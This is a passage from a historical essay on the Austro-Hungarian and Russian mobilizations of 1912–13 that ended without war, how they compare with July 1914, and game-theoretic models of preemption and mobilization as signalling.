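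But Nikola had begun to bargain before the call-up. On 29 April he offered Austria-Hungary Mount Lovćen, which overlooks Cattaro, if he could keep Scutari. He suggested that Austro-Hungarian troops advance on the mountain while his own men fired for show, so that he could tell his people he had yielded to force. Britain and Russia were also pressing him, according to a Reuters report in the Auckland Star article *Scutari's Surrender* (1913). In late April the Austro-Hungarian ambassador in London suspected that Russia and France already knew Nikola would give in. The military threat probably hastened his decision, since he had ignored the blockade for a month, but he also had no great power prepared to defend him.

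On 24 April Sazonov told the Austro-Hungarian ambassador that the fall of Scutari did not change the town's future. The Austro-Hungarian military attaché in St Petersburg reported that the Tsar was angry with Nikola, and that Sazonov and Kokovtsov mainly feared Austria-Hungary would act without the other powers. Russia did not raise its own forces. However, a Russian grand duke asked the attaché whether Austria-Hungary would stop at Scutari, which suggests Russia might have been less tolerant of the annexation Conrad wanted.

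Germany supported Vienna from the start. On 25 April its foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, promised to support military action against Montenegro even if the other powers objected. Two days later the German military attaché in Vienna told Conrad that William II did not want a European war, although the German General Staff considered one unavoidable. Because Russia was unwilling to fight for Scutari, Jagow's promise carried much less risk than Germany's promises of November 1912.

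Nikola's announcement came before Vienna had sent its ultimatum. Conrad and most of the ministers wanted to send it anyway, so that Montenegro would visibly submit to Austria-Hungary. Berchtold replied that he could not threaten a king who was known to be giving way. Stürgkh called this sentimental politics, but Francis Joseph sided with Berchtold. The Emperor had agreed on 30 April to refuse a late retreat, but he had not ordered the three corps to mobilize, so he never had to decide whether to hold to that decision.

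According to the editors at the Austrian Academy of Sciences, Francis Joseph released the Bosnian reservists on 9 May, six days after calling them up, and the Bosnian government lifted its emergency decrees on 15 May. About 1,000 sailors and marines from the international fleet took over Scutari on 14 May, so Montenegrin troops were still in the town when Austria-Hungary sent the new reservists home. Austria-Hungary could risk trusting Nikola because its two southern corps still had their earlier reinforcements.

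### An ultimatum without a mobilization

In the summer of 1913 Serbia, Greece, Romania and the Ottoman Empire defeated Bulgaria in the Second Balkan War. Serbia emerged larger and more confident. It had still not withdrawn completely from Albania, and in September a revolt by Albanians living under Serbian rule gave Serbia a reason to send troops across the new border.

Vienna first warned Belgrade in friendly terms. On 3 October the ministers met to discuss the budget, and Berchtold told them that if Serbia occupied strategic points inside Albania, Austria-Hungary would have to accept it or send an ultimatum. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Gemeinsamer Ministerrat, Wien, 3. Oktober 1913* records the discussion. Count István Tisza, who had become Hungarian prime minister in June, argued that the great powers had embarrassed themselves all year by making joint demands that nobody obeyed,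 and that a single power visibly ready to go to extremes made more of an impression. He wanted to inflict a diplomatic defeat on Serbia, or a military one if necessary, but he opposed taking Serbian territory.

Conrad again wanted to settle the whole Serbian question. He said Serbia should either join the monarchy, with a status like Bavaria's in the German Empire, or face war while conditions were favourable. Berchtold sympathized but expected Austria-Hungary's allies to hold it back. Serbia's prime minister, Pašić, was in Vienna that day and had just assured Berchtold that Serbia wanted decades of good relations. Biliński believed Pašić, because Serbia needed time to absorb its conquests, and predicted Serbia would not give Austria-Hungary an excuse to fight.

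Serbia kept giving evasive answers about Albania, and the other powers did not agree on a joint protest. On 18 October the Austro-Hungarian chargé d'affaires in Belgrade, Wilhelm von Storck, received orders to deliver an ultimatum. The note gave Serbia eight days to withdraw its troops, or Austria-Hungary would take "appropriate measures", as *The First World War* quotes it. Germany declared its full support the same day. Russia would not back Serbia in keeping the territory, and Serbia was openly breaking the London agreement by staying there. On 20 October, with six days left, the Serbian government promised to leave.

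Austria-Hungary does not seem to have mobilized. The ministers ordered no call-up on 3 October, and there is no sign of one before Serbia complied. The note's vague wording let Vienna decide later what to do. Francis Joseph was open to using force as long as it was to enforce the London decisions. Berchtold suggested crossing the Sava and occupying the Serbian town of Šabac until Serbia gave way.

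Mental Floss' *Serbs Back Down, But Kaiser Warns of Coming Race War* states that Conrad had by then persuaded Berchtold to accept a military solution. The plan for Šabac indicates that Berchtold was still considering a much smaller operation. Conrad rejected it, telling him "either we want war or we don't", and urged the Emperor to fight a war to the end.

### The two crises and the winter standoff

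| | Winter 1912–13 | Scutari, April–May 1913 | October 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austro-Hungarian measures | About 100,000 extra men in five corps | 48,000 Bosnian reservists for six days, with two corps already reinforced | No known call-up |
| Russian measures | Probably 350,000 to 400,000 conscripts kept in service | No increase | No increase |
| German position | Promised support in November, drew back in December | Promised support even for action by Austria-Hungary alone | Full support |
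| Result | Both powers reduced their forces in March | Montenegro left Scutari | Serbia left Albania |

In the two later crises, unlike in the winter, Austria-Hungary could threaten and stand down without negotiating with Russia about troops. These crises are therefore evidence that a great power could frighten a small state with limited measures or none, but they do not show whether two great powers could stop after both had begun to mobilize.

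The October ultimatum also cost much less than the earlier threats, but only because Serbia complied. If Serbia had refused, Austria-Hungary would have had to start preparing an attack or abandon its demand. Conrad warned that the army would not tolerate another mobilization that gained no territory.

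## What the governments learned, and why July 1914 ended in war

Austria-Hungary's next confrontation with Serbia came nine months after the October ultimatum and led to war. By then the governments had been through four crises in five years, and they disagreed about why those crises had ended peacefully. Ministers in Vienna thought Serbia gave way only to open threats, while Grey credited his conference in London. Russian leaders thought they had kept the peace by making too many concessions.

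### What Vienna learned about threats and about Germany

Serbia had backed down over the annexation in March 1909, over the Adriatic port in January 1913 and over Albania in October 1913. Vienna won the last of these disputes most easily. The great powers had made joint demands over Scutari for weeks without result, but within two days of receiving a single Austro-Hungarian note, Serbia promised to leave Albania. This seemed to prove Tisza right, since he had argued for acting alone.

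The ministers could easily read too much into these successes. Serbia yielded each time because Russia would not fight over the issue at stake, and none of the demands threatened Serbia's independence. The three retreats were therefore poor evidence of what Serbia or Russia would do if Vienna asked for more.

Austria-Hungary's leaders had also learned that mobilizing as a threat was costly. In 1913 Krobatin and Conrad had both objected to mobilizing again without a lasting gain. Each peaceful stand-down thus made the next one harder to defend, and a minister who ordered another mobilization would have a reason to go to war that he had not had in 1908.

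Germany had drawn back in December 1912 but offered Austria-Hungary full support in October 1913, when Russia was not going to intervene. Berchtold could not tell from this whether Germany would stand by Austria-Hungary in a crisis that Russia took seriously, so he had good reason to obtain a firm promise before making another move.

The Balkan Wars also convinced elites in both Vienna and Budapest that the Austro-Hungarian army needed more men, according to 1914-1918-Online. Hungarian politicians had long resisted increases, and *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914* (Stevenson, 2016) attributes the end of their resistance to the same crisis. A new army law followed in 1914.

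Conrad, the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, nevertheless thought the odds had worsened. In 1914 he said that a war in 1908–09 would have been a game with open cards, and one in 1912–13 still a game with some chances, but that now it was *va banque*, staking everything on one card. He had urged war in both earlier crises, so he was also reproaching the men who had refused him. But his staff also estimated that the odds had worsened, since Russia had rebuilt its army in the meantime. Greater confidence on Conrad's part therefore does not explain why Austria-Hungary went to war in 1914.

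Stevenson calls 1914 a relatively favourable moment for a Balkan campaign, because two wars had run down Serbia's finances, weapons and ammunition, and in the spring Serbia was searching desperately for rifles. This is compatible with Conrad's view, because the odds were good against Serbia alone and bad if Russia joined in.

### What Russia learned

The Russian press called the defeat of 1909 a "diplomatic Tsushima", after the 1905 battle in which Japan destroyed a Russian fleet. According to Roads to the Great War (2025), Count Thurn, the Austro-Hungarian ambassador in St Petersburg, repeatedly reported during the crises of 1912–13 his view that Russia's leaders badly needed peace but would accept even a nearly hopeless war rather than another humiliation. Hohenlohe had come home with a similar impression in February 1913.

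During the crises of 1912 and 1913, Russia stopped supporting Serbia's claim to a port, accepted that Scutari would go to Albania, and refused to back Serbia in October 1913. Many Russians saw these decisions as further retreats, and officials in Vienna could see them as proof that Thurn had exaggerated. Russia's restraint made its leaders determined not to give way again, but it also made their warnings less believable abroad.

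The General Staff drew more technical lessons. Bruce Menning argues in *The Mobilization Crises of 1912 and 1914 in Russian Perspective* (2017) that historians have overlooked links between the mobilization crises of 1912 and 1914. One link was a railway. According to Sergeev, the variant of the 1912 war plan directed mainly against Austria-Hungary called for the Russian armies on that front to gather along a line from Ivangorod through Lublin and Kholm to Dubno and Proskurov, which curved around Austrian Galicia.

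During the crisis that autumn, Russian planners found that an Austro-Hungarian attack could reach a key railway line. The reinforced corps in Galicia might have advanced before the main Russian force was in place. Staff officers who remembered this had reason to start preparing earlier in the next crisis, even if their government did not want war.

Russia's ministers may also have had less information in July 1914. In November and December 1912 Agent No. 25, Russia's informant in the Austro-Hungarian army, sent at least five reports on the crisis. Sukhomlinov, the war minister, vouched for him to the other ministers. If the agent was Colonel Redl, Russia lost him in May 1913, when Redl's superiors exposed him and he killed himself.

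Four days after Russia and Austria-Hungary announced their troop reductions, Nicholas II approved the regulation on the "period preparatory to war". The regulation was meant to speed up a later mobilization by doing part of the work while diplomats were still talking. Sergeev describes provisions for possible conflicts not only on the western border but also in the Caucasus, Turkestan and the Far East, at a combined cost of 95 million roubles to five ministries.

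Stevenson points out that the preparatory period was not the same as mobilization. Even so, German intelligence detected it when Russia put it into effect in July 1914. In 1912 Russia had taken its measures one at a time over several weeks. The new regulation allowed it to begin many of them together, so a foreign observer could more easily mistake them for the start of a mobilization.

The time of year also limited Russia's options in July 1914. In autumn 1912 Russia could strengthen its army by keeping a conscript class that was due to go home. In July 1914 the oldest class was not due to leave for months, so an order to keep it would have added no men. Russian ministers therefore lacked the substitute for mobilization that Kokovtsov, by his own account, had offered the Tsar on 23 November 1912.

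### What Grey learned

Grey had good reason to think conferences worked. The ambassadors at his conference had settled the dispute over a Serbian port and decided who should have Scutari. In April 1913 the British ambassador in Vienna, Fairfax Cartwright, reported that Britain's prestige in the region was supreme and that the powers would probably accept whatever Grey advised. Austria-Hungary and Russia had also kept enlarged armies facing each other for the first three months of the conference. Grey could reasonably conclude that military measures short of an attack left time for diplomacy.

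In July 1914 he recognized the danger early but did little about it for more than three weeks. He then proposed another conference of ambassadors and concentrated on keeping armies from crossing frontiers, but made little effort to stop Russia from mobilizing. In 1915 he told a friend that a conference could have settled the outstanding points within a fortnight, and that Germany's refusal had decided the question of peace or war. By then he had an interest in blaming Germany, but he had proposed the conference in July 1914, so he probably believed what he said.

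The precedent was weaker than Grey thought. Austria-Hungary had accepted the conference in 1912 and gained most of what it wanted there. The ambassadors had been negotiating over towns and borders, which they could trade against each other. Germany had also been pulling back from its promises to Vienna. Russia had kept its conscripts in service but had not mobilized, so that winter did not show that talks could survive a Russian mobilization.

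Many Austro-Hungarian leaders had concluded from the crises of 1913 that a conference failed unless it was backed by a threat of force. Montenegro had defied the London conference's decision on Scutari until it expected an Austro-Hungarian attack, and Serbia had stayed in Albania until it received an ultimatum. These leaders therefore had little faith in the new conference that Grey proposed in July 1914.

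Historians disagree about whether Grey could have changed the outcome. Röhl's contribution to Levy, Mulligan and colleagues' *Beginning the Great War* (2014) credits British deterrence with helping to prevent war in December 1912. Haldane warned the German ambassador that month, before Austria-Hungary had attacked anyone. In 1914 Grey did not give a comparable warning until 29 July, the day after Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. An earlier warning might have helped, but this comparison depends on Röhl's account of 1912, which is disputed.

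### July 1914 without the earlier restraints

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb killed Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo. Berchtold sent an envoy to Berlin, and on 5 and 6 July William II and Bethmann promised German support even if Russia intervened. On 23 July Austria-Hungary's ministers gave Serbia 48 hours to accept demands they expected it to refuse. Serbia accepted most of them, but it would not let Austro-Hungarian officials take part in a criminal inquiry on its territory. Russia began its preparatory period on 26 July, Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, and by 4 August every European great power except Italy was at war.

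| Restraint | In 1912–13 | In July 1914 |
|---|---|---|
| German caution | Germany drew back from its promise in December 1912 | Germany promised support in advance and urged Vienna to act quickly |
| Opponents of war in Vienna | Francis Joseph, Berchtold and, from late December 1912, Franz Ferdinand | Tisza alone, until the middle of the month |
| Opponents of mobilization in St Petersburg | Kokovtsov and Sazonov | Kokovtsov was out of office, and Sazonov wanted to stand firm |
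| Conference | All the great powers took part | Germany and Austria-Hungary refused |
| Serbian concessions | Austria-Hungary accepted them | Austria-Hungary rejected them as incomplete |

### Which of the changes mattered

Levy and Mulligan made the most systematic comparison of these crises in a 2021 study. They asked why the July 1914 crisis led to a great-power war when the crises of 1905, 1908–09, 1911 and 1912–13 did not. They compared the July crisis with the three Balkan crises of 1912–13: the winter standoff, Scutari and the October ultimatum. These cases were close together in time and involved the same rivals, so much of the background was the same.

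The powers had nearly the same alliances and political systems in 1914 as in 1912. Nationalism and the armies' preference for the offensive were strong in both years. Conditions present in every crisis may have made war possible, but they cannot by themselves explain why only one crisis ended in war. Levy and Mulligan therefore set aside explanations that rest on slow-moving social, cultural or structural causes. Their reasoning also weakens the claim that war was automatic in 1914, because the call-up procedures and railway timetables that supposedly left governments no choice already existed in 1912.

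By 1914 the balance of power in the Balkans had changed, and each great power had more to lose from a defeat there. The Ottoman Empire had lost almost all its European territory, Serbia had grown, and Bulgaria's former allies had beaten it. In spring 1913 the threat of a Bulgarian attack had helped keep Serbia from fighting for Montenegro. A year later Bulgaria was too weak to restrain Serbia in the same way. Romania, which Conrad had still counted as an ally in January 1913, had joined the war against Bulgaria on Serbia's side. Russia had lost influence in Bulgaria, so it had more reason to stand by Serbia.

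Levy and Mulligan also consider how far each power trusted its allies and feared for its reputation. France had become more willing to support Russia in a quarrel that began in the Balkans. Stevenson adds that by 1911–12 the French General Staff was increasingly confident that the two countries could win a European war, and told the Russians so. Russia and Austria-Hungary each believed that another retreat would damage its standing as a great power. Germany's promise of support on 5–6 July 1914 removed much of the doubt that had restrained Vienna in December 1912.

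The last group of changes concerns individuals. In February 1914 Nicholas II dismissed Kokovtsov, the minister who had argued most strongly against mobilizing in 1912. Levy and Mulligan give even more weight to the death of Franz Ferdinand. In their view the assassination was more than a pretext for war, because it removed the most powerful advocate of peace in Vienna and changed how the government made decisions. They think a similar crisis would probably have ended differently if Franz Ferdinand had still been alive.

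Dragutin Dimitrijević, known as Apis, was the Serbian officer whose secret organization armed Archduke Franz Ferdinand's assassins. Stevenson suggests that Apis may have mistaken the archduke for the leader of the war party and hoped to postpone a showdown by killing him.

Franz Ferdinand's record supports the counterfactual only in part. He had briefly favoured war in both 1909 and 1912, and Germany's reluctance changed his mind the second time. In July 1914 Germany promised support, so he would have faced the choice without one of his main reasons for caution. Francis Joseph and Berchtold, who had also resisted war in December 1912, chose it in 1914. Franz Ferdinand's death removed a third opponent, but it does not explain why the other two changed their minds. The German promise and the experience of 1913 explain more of that change.

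Kokovtsov's dismissal raises a similar problem. Sazonov had sided with him in November 1912, but in July 1914 Sazonov led the argument for firmness. Stevenson reports that the war and navy ministers supported Sazonov and were even enthusiastic about the possibility of fighting. Kokovtsov would have been far more isolated than in 1912. The Tsar had dismissed him largely because of domestic quarrels, so his absence had little to do with foreign policy. Sazonov's change of position was more closely connected to the earlier crises.

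### Whether repeated crises wore down restraint

If several leaders became readier to fight at about the same time, they may have been reacting to shared experience. Stevenson developed this argument in *Militarization and diplomacy in Europe before 1914* (1997). In a passage from that article, republished as *The Cumulative Breakdown of Peace by 1914* (2020), he argues that only a succession of crises could have had this effect, each more acute than the last and coming after a shorter interval. He compares Russian thinking after the annexation crisis to that of Western governments after 1938, when they regretted conceding so much to Hitler at Munich. He agrees that Germany and Austria-Hungary challenged their opponents more radically in 1914 than before, but traces their willingness to do so to the earlier crises.

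Military measures were an important part of this process. Stevenson calculates that by early 1913 European armies had nearly 750,000 more men under arms than their normal peacetime strength. Russia's retained conscripts and Austria-Hungary's reservists made up at least three quarters of these extra men. He also detects a change of tone in confidential memoranda as repeated alerts accustomed leaders to the idea of war.

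The extra men went home, but governments then enlarged their armies permanently. Russia's humiliation in 1909 encouraged it to reorganize its army in 1910. The reorganization allowed Russia to mobilize faster and alarmed staff officers in Berlin and Vienna. After the Agadir crisis of 1911, a confrontation with France over Morocco, Germany gave its army priority over its navy. The First Balkan War led to a further German army law in 1913, and France responded by extending military service from two years to three. Russia's "Great Programme" of army expansion, which was less directly connected to the Balkans, received final approval on 7 July 1914. Military spending by the six great powers rose by about half between 1908 and 1913.

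These laws gave Germany a reason to prefer an early war. In March 1914 Moltke told Bethmann that Germany had already carried out most of its 1913 law. France had called up two classes of conscripts at once, so two thirds of its soldiers were new recruits. By 1917–18, however, Russia would have a larger army and could move its mobilized divisions to the front up to 30 per cent faster. The German government was running a deficit and would have found it very hard to pay for another expansion. Conrad had argued for preventive war on similar grounds in Vienna for years without success. In 1914 the argument also carried weight in Berlin, and Austria-Hungary could not risk war with Russia without German support.

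Stevenson's account helps to explain why Sazonov and Berchtold both became less willing to compromise, which Levy and Mulligan's emphasis on the archduke does not. But troop numbers peaked in the winter of 1912–13 and were lower in the Scutari and October crises, so the Balkan crises did not become steadily more militarized. If military alerts alone had worn down the fear of war, Vienna should have been most willing to fight in early 1913, when the armies were largest, but it reached an agreement with Russia instead.

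In Vienna, the effects of the mobilizations outlasted the stand-down because ministers and generals resented having paid for large call-ups that brought no lasting settlement with Serbia, rather than because they had grown used to danger. The evidence from London suggests a different effect. Grey had seen dangerous crises end peacefully and expected the same again, so he took risks in 1914 out of confidence in diplomacy, though he was no more willing to accept war than before.

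An arms race did not have to end in war either. In the same chapter, Stevenson describes a similar build-up between 1887 and 1893 that led to a fairly stable balance. He considers the race before 1914 necessary but not sufficient for the war. In his view, the danger comes when one side expects to decline while the other grows stronger, as generals on both sides had reason to expect before the Franco-Prussian War of 1870.

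### Why war had not come earlier

In a 1972 essay, the historian Paul Schroeder regarded the First World War as a normal result of how the great powers had been dealing with each other, and thought its long postponement needed more explanation than its outbreak. In his view, the other powers had stopped treating Austria-Hungary's survival as a common interest, although the European order depended on it. Verso Books' *Prudence vs Recklessness Assessing Responsibility for World War I* takes the same "systemic breakdown" approach. It contrasts this with accounts that blame a long series of aggressive German and Austro-Hungarian actions, from the naval challenge to Britain to the July ultimatum. A systemic account interprets many of those actions differently and examines the conduct of more states.

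The stood-down mobilizations are useful for studying Schroeder's question because the causes of each peaceful ending are fairly clear. Most of those causes were temporary. Russia was too weak to fight in 1909, but its army recovered. Germany restrained Vienna in the winter of 1912–13 but encouraged it in July 1914. Serbia yielded when Vienna asked for limited concessions. The London conference came closest to a permanent safeguard, but no treaty required Austria-Hungary to attend another.

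The peaceful end of all four crises between 1908 and 1913 is compatible with either a serious or a modest risk of general war in each. If the risk had been one in four each time, the chance of avoiding war in all four would still have been 0.75⁴, or about 32 per cent. If it had been one in ten, the chance would have been about 66 per cent. This calculation treats the crises as independent, which Stevenson would dispute, since he thinks each one made the next more dangerous.

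Levy and Mulligan's findings are harder for Schroeder to accommodate. If the presence of one archduke could probably have changed the outcome, the system had not made war in July 1914 unavoidable. Schroeder's approach suggests the reply that the quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia would have continued, and with it the risk of another crisis. The evidence from Vienna favours Levy and Mulligan on timing. Francis Joseph and Berchtold refused to attack Serbia in December 1912, under the same alliances as in 1914, and agreed to attack once Germany had promised its support in advance. If they had refused again, they would still have had an enlarged Serbia on their border and a Russian army that was growing every year.

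## How scholars have explained mobilizations that did not lead to war

Scholars have studied mobilization mainly to explain July 1914. In 1969 the British historian A. J. P. Taylor gave the claim that mobilization led automatically to war its best-known name, "war by timetable". But any theory of why mobilization leads to war also has to explain the Balkan crisis mobilizations of 1908 to 1913 that were stood down without war.

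### Mutual alarm and the cult of the offensive

The American economist Thomas Schelling described how two sides can end up fighting when neither wants to in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), published when both superpowers feared a surprise nuclear attack. In his example, a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other is thinking the same. Schelling applied this reasoning to 1914 in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Railways had given an advantage to the army that started first, so a government that waited to find out what its neighbour intended might be left at a serious disadvantage.

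Alarming news sets off this process only if waiting is also dangerous. In October 1908 Conrad reported that Serbia had called up its whole army, but Austria-Hungary could safely wait, and it did. In the winter of 1912–13, the conscripts Russia had kept in service made waiting safer for Russia but riskier for Austria-Hungary.

Van Evera argued in 1984 that governments were so afraid to wait because a "cult of the offensive" had spread through Europe's armies. Repeating rifles, machine guns and barbed wire had strengthened the defender, as the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War had shown, but officers increasingly believed that attackers would win quickly. The French general Ferdinand Foch claimed that better firearms helped the attacker. He reasoned that if 2,000 men attack 1,000 and every man fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders, and if every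 man fires ten times a minute, they fire 10,000 more. He ignored the fact that the defenders shoot from cover at men crossing open ground.

According to Van Evera, a government that believes conquest is easy will think even a small head start is worth having. It will want to mobilize first, and it will hide its plans and grievances to avoid provoking the other side into moving, which leaves diplomats with less information. It will also hurry, because a temporary weakness in either army seems to matter more.

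Van Evera also widened the idea of preemption to cover any attack or mobilization meant to forestall another state's attack or mobilization. He describes Russia's mobilizations in 1914 as attempts to forestall other mobilizations, and the German attack on Liège as an attempt to forestall Belgian defensive preparations. A mobilization can therefore be preemptive even if the leaders who order it see no advantage in attacking first.

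European armies believed in the offensive throughout 1908–1913, so the belief did not make war inevitable in every crisis. Van Evera's argument fits the record better if it applies mainly to the later stages of a crisis, once general mobilization has begun. Who held the belief also matters. Conrad did, but Francis Joseph and Berchtold made the decisions, and they worried more about Russia, money and Germany's support than about losing a few days.

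### Whether leaders knew what mobilization meant

Schelling and Van Evera both allow for a war that no government wanted. The American historian Marc Trachtenberg disputed this account of 1914 in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990–91), arguing that civilian and military leaders understood that general mobilization meant war. On his reading, Russia's leaders ordered it because they had concluded that war was unavoidable, not because the generals' timetables left them no choice.

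Kokovtsov's warning on 23 November 1912 that mobilization would mean war supports Trachtenberg's view that leaders understood the danger. The Tsar's plan to mobilize is evidence against it, because Nicholas had not understood the danger until his ministers explained it. If most leaders did understand it, the peaceful crises look less like luck, because governments chose to retain conscripts and reinforce garrisons knowing that a general mobilization would be far more dangerous.

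Trachtenberg returned to the subject in a debate with two critics, introduced by the political scientist Robert Jervis (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017), in *New Light on 1914?*). He doubted that military pressures had overwhelmed a working diplomatic process in 1914, for two reasons. First, the continental governments had paid astonishingly little attention to the terms of a possible settlement. Second, he drew on Schelling's work on bargaining to argue that states compromise because they fear war, so much of the pressure to settle builds only as war gets closer. Germany could therefore refuse concessions until very late without being committed to war.

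The winter of 1912–13 fits this second argument fairly well. For three months, Berchtold used the reinforced corps to support a negotiation that was already going his way. But the governments also spent those months discussing specific towns and borders, which they failed to do in July 1914.

Trachtenberg argued more broadly that German, Russian and French leaders had all thought in terms of preventive war, and that Germany had been reacting to Russian moves. The political scientist Dale Copeland objected that Trachtenberg had not asked which outcomes each government preferred. In Copeland's view, Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia, because this was perhaps its last good chance to fight Russia. France and Russia preferred peace and mobilized only because they expected war within days. On this view, the exact order of the mobilizations would matter little.

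The historian Stephen Schuker reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. He argued that in France and Russia mostly soldiers thought in terms of preventive war, and they had little power. He also argued that German leaders had no intelligence showing that a rearmed Russia would turn hostile. Jervis declined to judge the dispute, but he added that German fears of a rearmed Russia did not look unreasonable.

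Copeland's question is also useful for the earlier crises. In 1909 and again in 1913, Conrad preferred war with Serbia to any likely settlement, but the Emperor and his foreign ministers did not. Both times the army stood down because Conrad could not order a war himself. Copeland's approach explains less about how close a crisis came to accidental war, since a government that prefers peace may still strike if it expects an attack.

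### When fear of an attack justifies attacking

A simple calculation shows how much fear this takes. Let P be the value of peace to a government, F the value of striking first and S the value of being struck. Let q be the probability that the other side is about to strike. Assume that the government gets F whenever it strikes, whatever the other side was planning. If it waits, it gets P with probability 1 − q and S with probability q. Striking is then the better choice if

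F > (1 − q)P + qS.

If peace is better than being struck, a government should strike first only when q > (P − F)/(P − S), where q is the chance it sees of being attacked, and P, F and S are the values of peace, striking first and being struck. Suppose, for illustration, that peace is worth 0 and being struck is worth −30. If striking first is worth −20, the government should strike only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 20/30, or about 0.67. If striking first is worth −5, a chance above 5/30, or about 0.17, is enough.

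Assuming that a striker always gets F overstates the striker's expected payoff, because two armies may attack at the same time. If a simultaneous attack is worth the average of F and S, the thresholds rise.

| Value of striking first (P = 0, S = −30) | Threshold if the striker always gets F | Threshold if a simultaneous attack is worth the average of F and S |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| −5 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

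For Austria-Hungary and Russia in the winter of 1912–13, −20 is closer to the truth than −5. The two armies needed about the same time to mobilize, so neither could expect to win by gaining a few days, and Austria-Hungary could not have sustained the long campaign that would have followed. At −20, Vienna would have had to consider a Russian attack twice as likely as not, and Berchtold clearly did not expect one. At −5, a one-in-six chance would have been enough, and a nervous minister might well have thought the danger was that high in early December.

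The estimate is less certain for Russia. Its planners discovered that an early Austro-Hungarian attack could reach an important railway, so they may have thought that being attacked first would be much worse than attacking first. A lower S makes a government readier to act. If S were −60 and F still −20, the Russian threshold would fall from 0.67 to 0.33.

Conrad's argument for preventive war depended instead on the value of peace (P), which he considered low because he expected peace to lead to a harder war later. If P is −25 and the value of striking (F) is −20, striking is better even when the chance of an enemy attack is zero. Berchtold and Conrad could therefore agree that Serbia was not about to attack and still disagree about whether to go to war.

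The inequality also shows why a first-strike advantage need not cause war when both governments prefer peace to striking. Both wait if each expects the other to wait, because q is then low, but both may strike if each expects an attack, even though nothing else has changed. Hohenlohe's visit to St Petersburg and the joint announcement of 11 March 1913 could therefore help keep the peace by changing what each government expected, even while Albania's borders were unsettled.

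A related model concerns whether any settlement could satisfy both sides. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a teaching page, explains that preemptive war occurs when the advantage of striking first exceeds the costs of war. Suppose, again only for illustration, that two states dispute something worth 100 points and that war costs each 15. If each has an even chance of winning no matter who attacks, attacking is worth 50 − 15 = 35, and any division that gives both sides at least 35 can keep the peace. If the attacker wins 60 per cent of the time, attacking is worth 45, so each side must get between 45 and 55. If the attacker wins 70 per cent of the time, attacking is worth 55 to each side, and no division of 100 points can give both that much.

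First-strike advantages are rarely large enough to rule out a bargain, but smaller ones still narrow the range of terms both sides would accept. In March 1913 that range was wide enough for Austria-Hungary and Russia to reach a deal, in which Russia gave way on Scutari and Austria-Hungary gave way on Dibra and Jakova.

### Mobilization as a signal

Schelling also suggested a reason to mobilize without wanting to fight. Any government can threaten war, so its opponent has little reason to believe the threat. According to Reiter's *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (2025), Schelling proposed in the 1950s that a state could make a commitment believable by tying its own hands, making retreat difficult or impossible.

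Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a leader can make a threat believable. He ties his hands when he makes a public commitment that would hurt him politically at home to abandon. He sinks costs when he spends money in advance that he cannot recover whatever happens, for example by mobilizing troops. Fearon analysed a simple game for each case. Leaders did not bluff in either game, meaning that they never sent a signal and then backed down when challenged. They did better on average by tying their hands, although this created a greater risk of war. Fearon found it puzzling that real governments sometimes bluff.

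Serbia's call-up in 1908 may have been a bluff. The government spent millions of dinars on an army that its foreign minister, Milovanović, thought could not fight, and Serbia gave way in March 1909. But the call-up was a bluff only if Serbia meant it to threaten Austria-Hungary, and Milovanović told his envoys to describe it as an ordinary precaution.

The Austro-Hungarian crises also blur Fearon's distinction between sinking costs and tying hands. Money already spent is gone whether a government fights or not, so it should not affect the next decision. But in May 1913 Krobatin wanted war with Montenegro to justify the expense of mobilizing. That expense would have tied the ministers' hands, because the public and the army would have blamed them for a mobilization that brought no gain.

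Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argued that mobilization also ties a state's hands more directly. It costs money whatever happens, but it raises the chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive than it was relative to giving in. In his model, one state holds a territory and decides how many troops to mobilize. A challenger sees this and decides whether to mobilize too. The holder can then give up the territory, attack, or resist. If it resists, the challenger must attack or back down. Only the challenger knows how much it values the territory, on a scale from 0 to 1.

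If the holder mobilizes m₁ and the challenger mobilizes m₂, the challenger's attack succeeds with probability λm₂/(λm₂ + m₁). Here λ measures the advantage of attacking first, and Slantchev sets it at 0.99, which slightly favours the defender. His two examples differ only in how much the challenger would suffer in a war.

| | War is costly for the challenger (0.35) | War is cheap for the challenger (0.01) |
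|---|---|---|
| Holder's mobilization | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Challengers that back down | Those that value the territory below 0.33 | Those that value it below 0.36 |
| Mobilization that makes the holder give way | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Challengers that fight | None | Those that value it between 0.36 and 0.55 |
| Chance of war | 0 | 19 per cent |

In the second example, the challengers that value the territory most avoid war by mobilizing a force so large that the holder gives way. Challengers that value it moderately are willing to fight for it, but they don't value it enough to justify so large a force, so they mobilize less and attack. By Slantchev's formula, a challenger that values the territory at 0.5 mobilizes about 0.10 before going to war. If the holder had known this value, it would have mobilized about 0.37 instead of 0.25, and the challenger would have backed down.

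The model therefore gives a reason why the largest mobilizations can end peacefully. The Balkan crises fit the model in one respect, since the armies were largest in the winter of 1912–13 and Austria-Hungary and Russia then reached an agreement. Troop numbers on a frontier are thus a poor measure of how close two governments are to war.

Slantchev's model also allows for bluffing. In his first example, some challengers mobilize even though they would back down if the state holding what is in dispute resisted. That state gives way because the larger enemy army has made resistance too risky. Slantchev suggests that mobilization may seem so dangerous because opponents can hardly tell a warning from real preparation, as when Russia kept conscripts past their term in 1912.

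The model does not fit the winter standoff in two respects. Its players cannot negotiate, so it cannot account for the joint reduction in March 1913. It also does not explain why both governments tried to hide their military preparations, through censorship in Vienna and official denials in St Petersburg, because a government that only wanted to send a signal would have let its opponent see the troops.

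The Purdue University dissertation *Signaling or Safeguarding* offers a better explanation for such half-hidden measures. It treats mobilization as a hedge, because the extra troops may deter the opponent and will be useful if deterrence fails. The hedge is more valuable to a government that dislikes risk and doubts that deterrence will work. Scholars still disagree about why visible mobilizations help a state get its way. Post and Sechser describe one group of theories in which retreating would hurt leaders politically, and another in which the troops change the balance of power.

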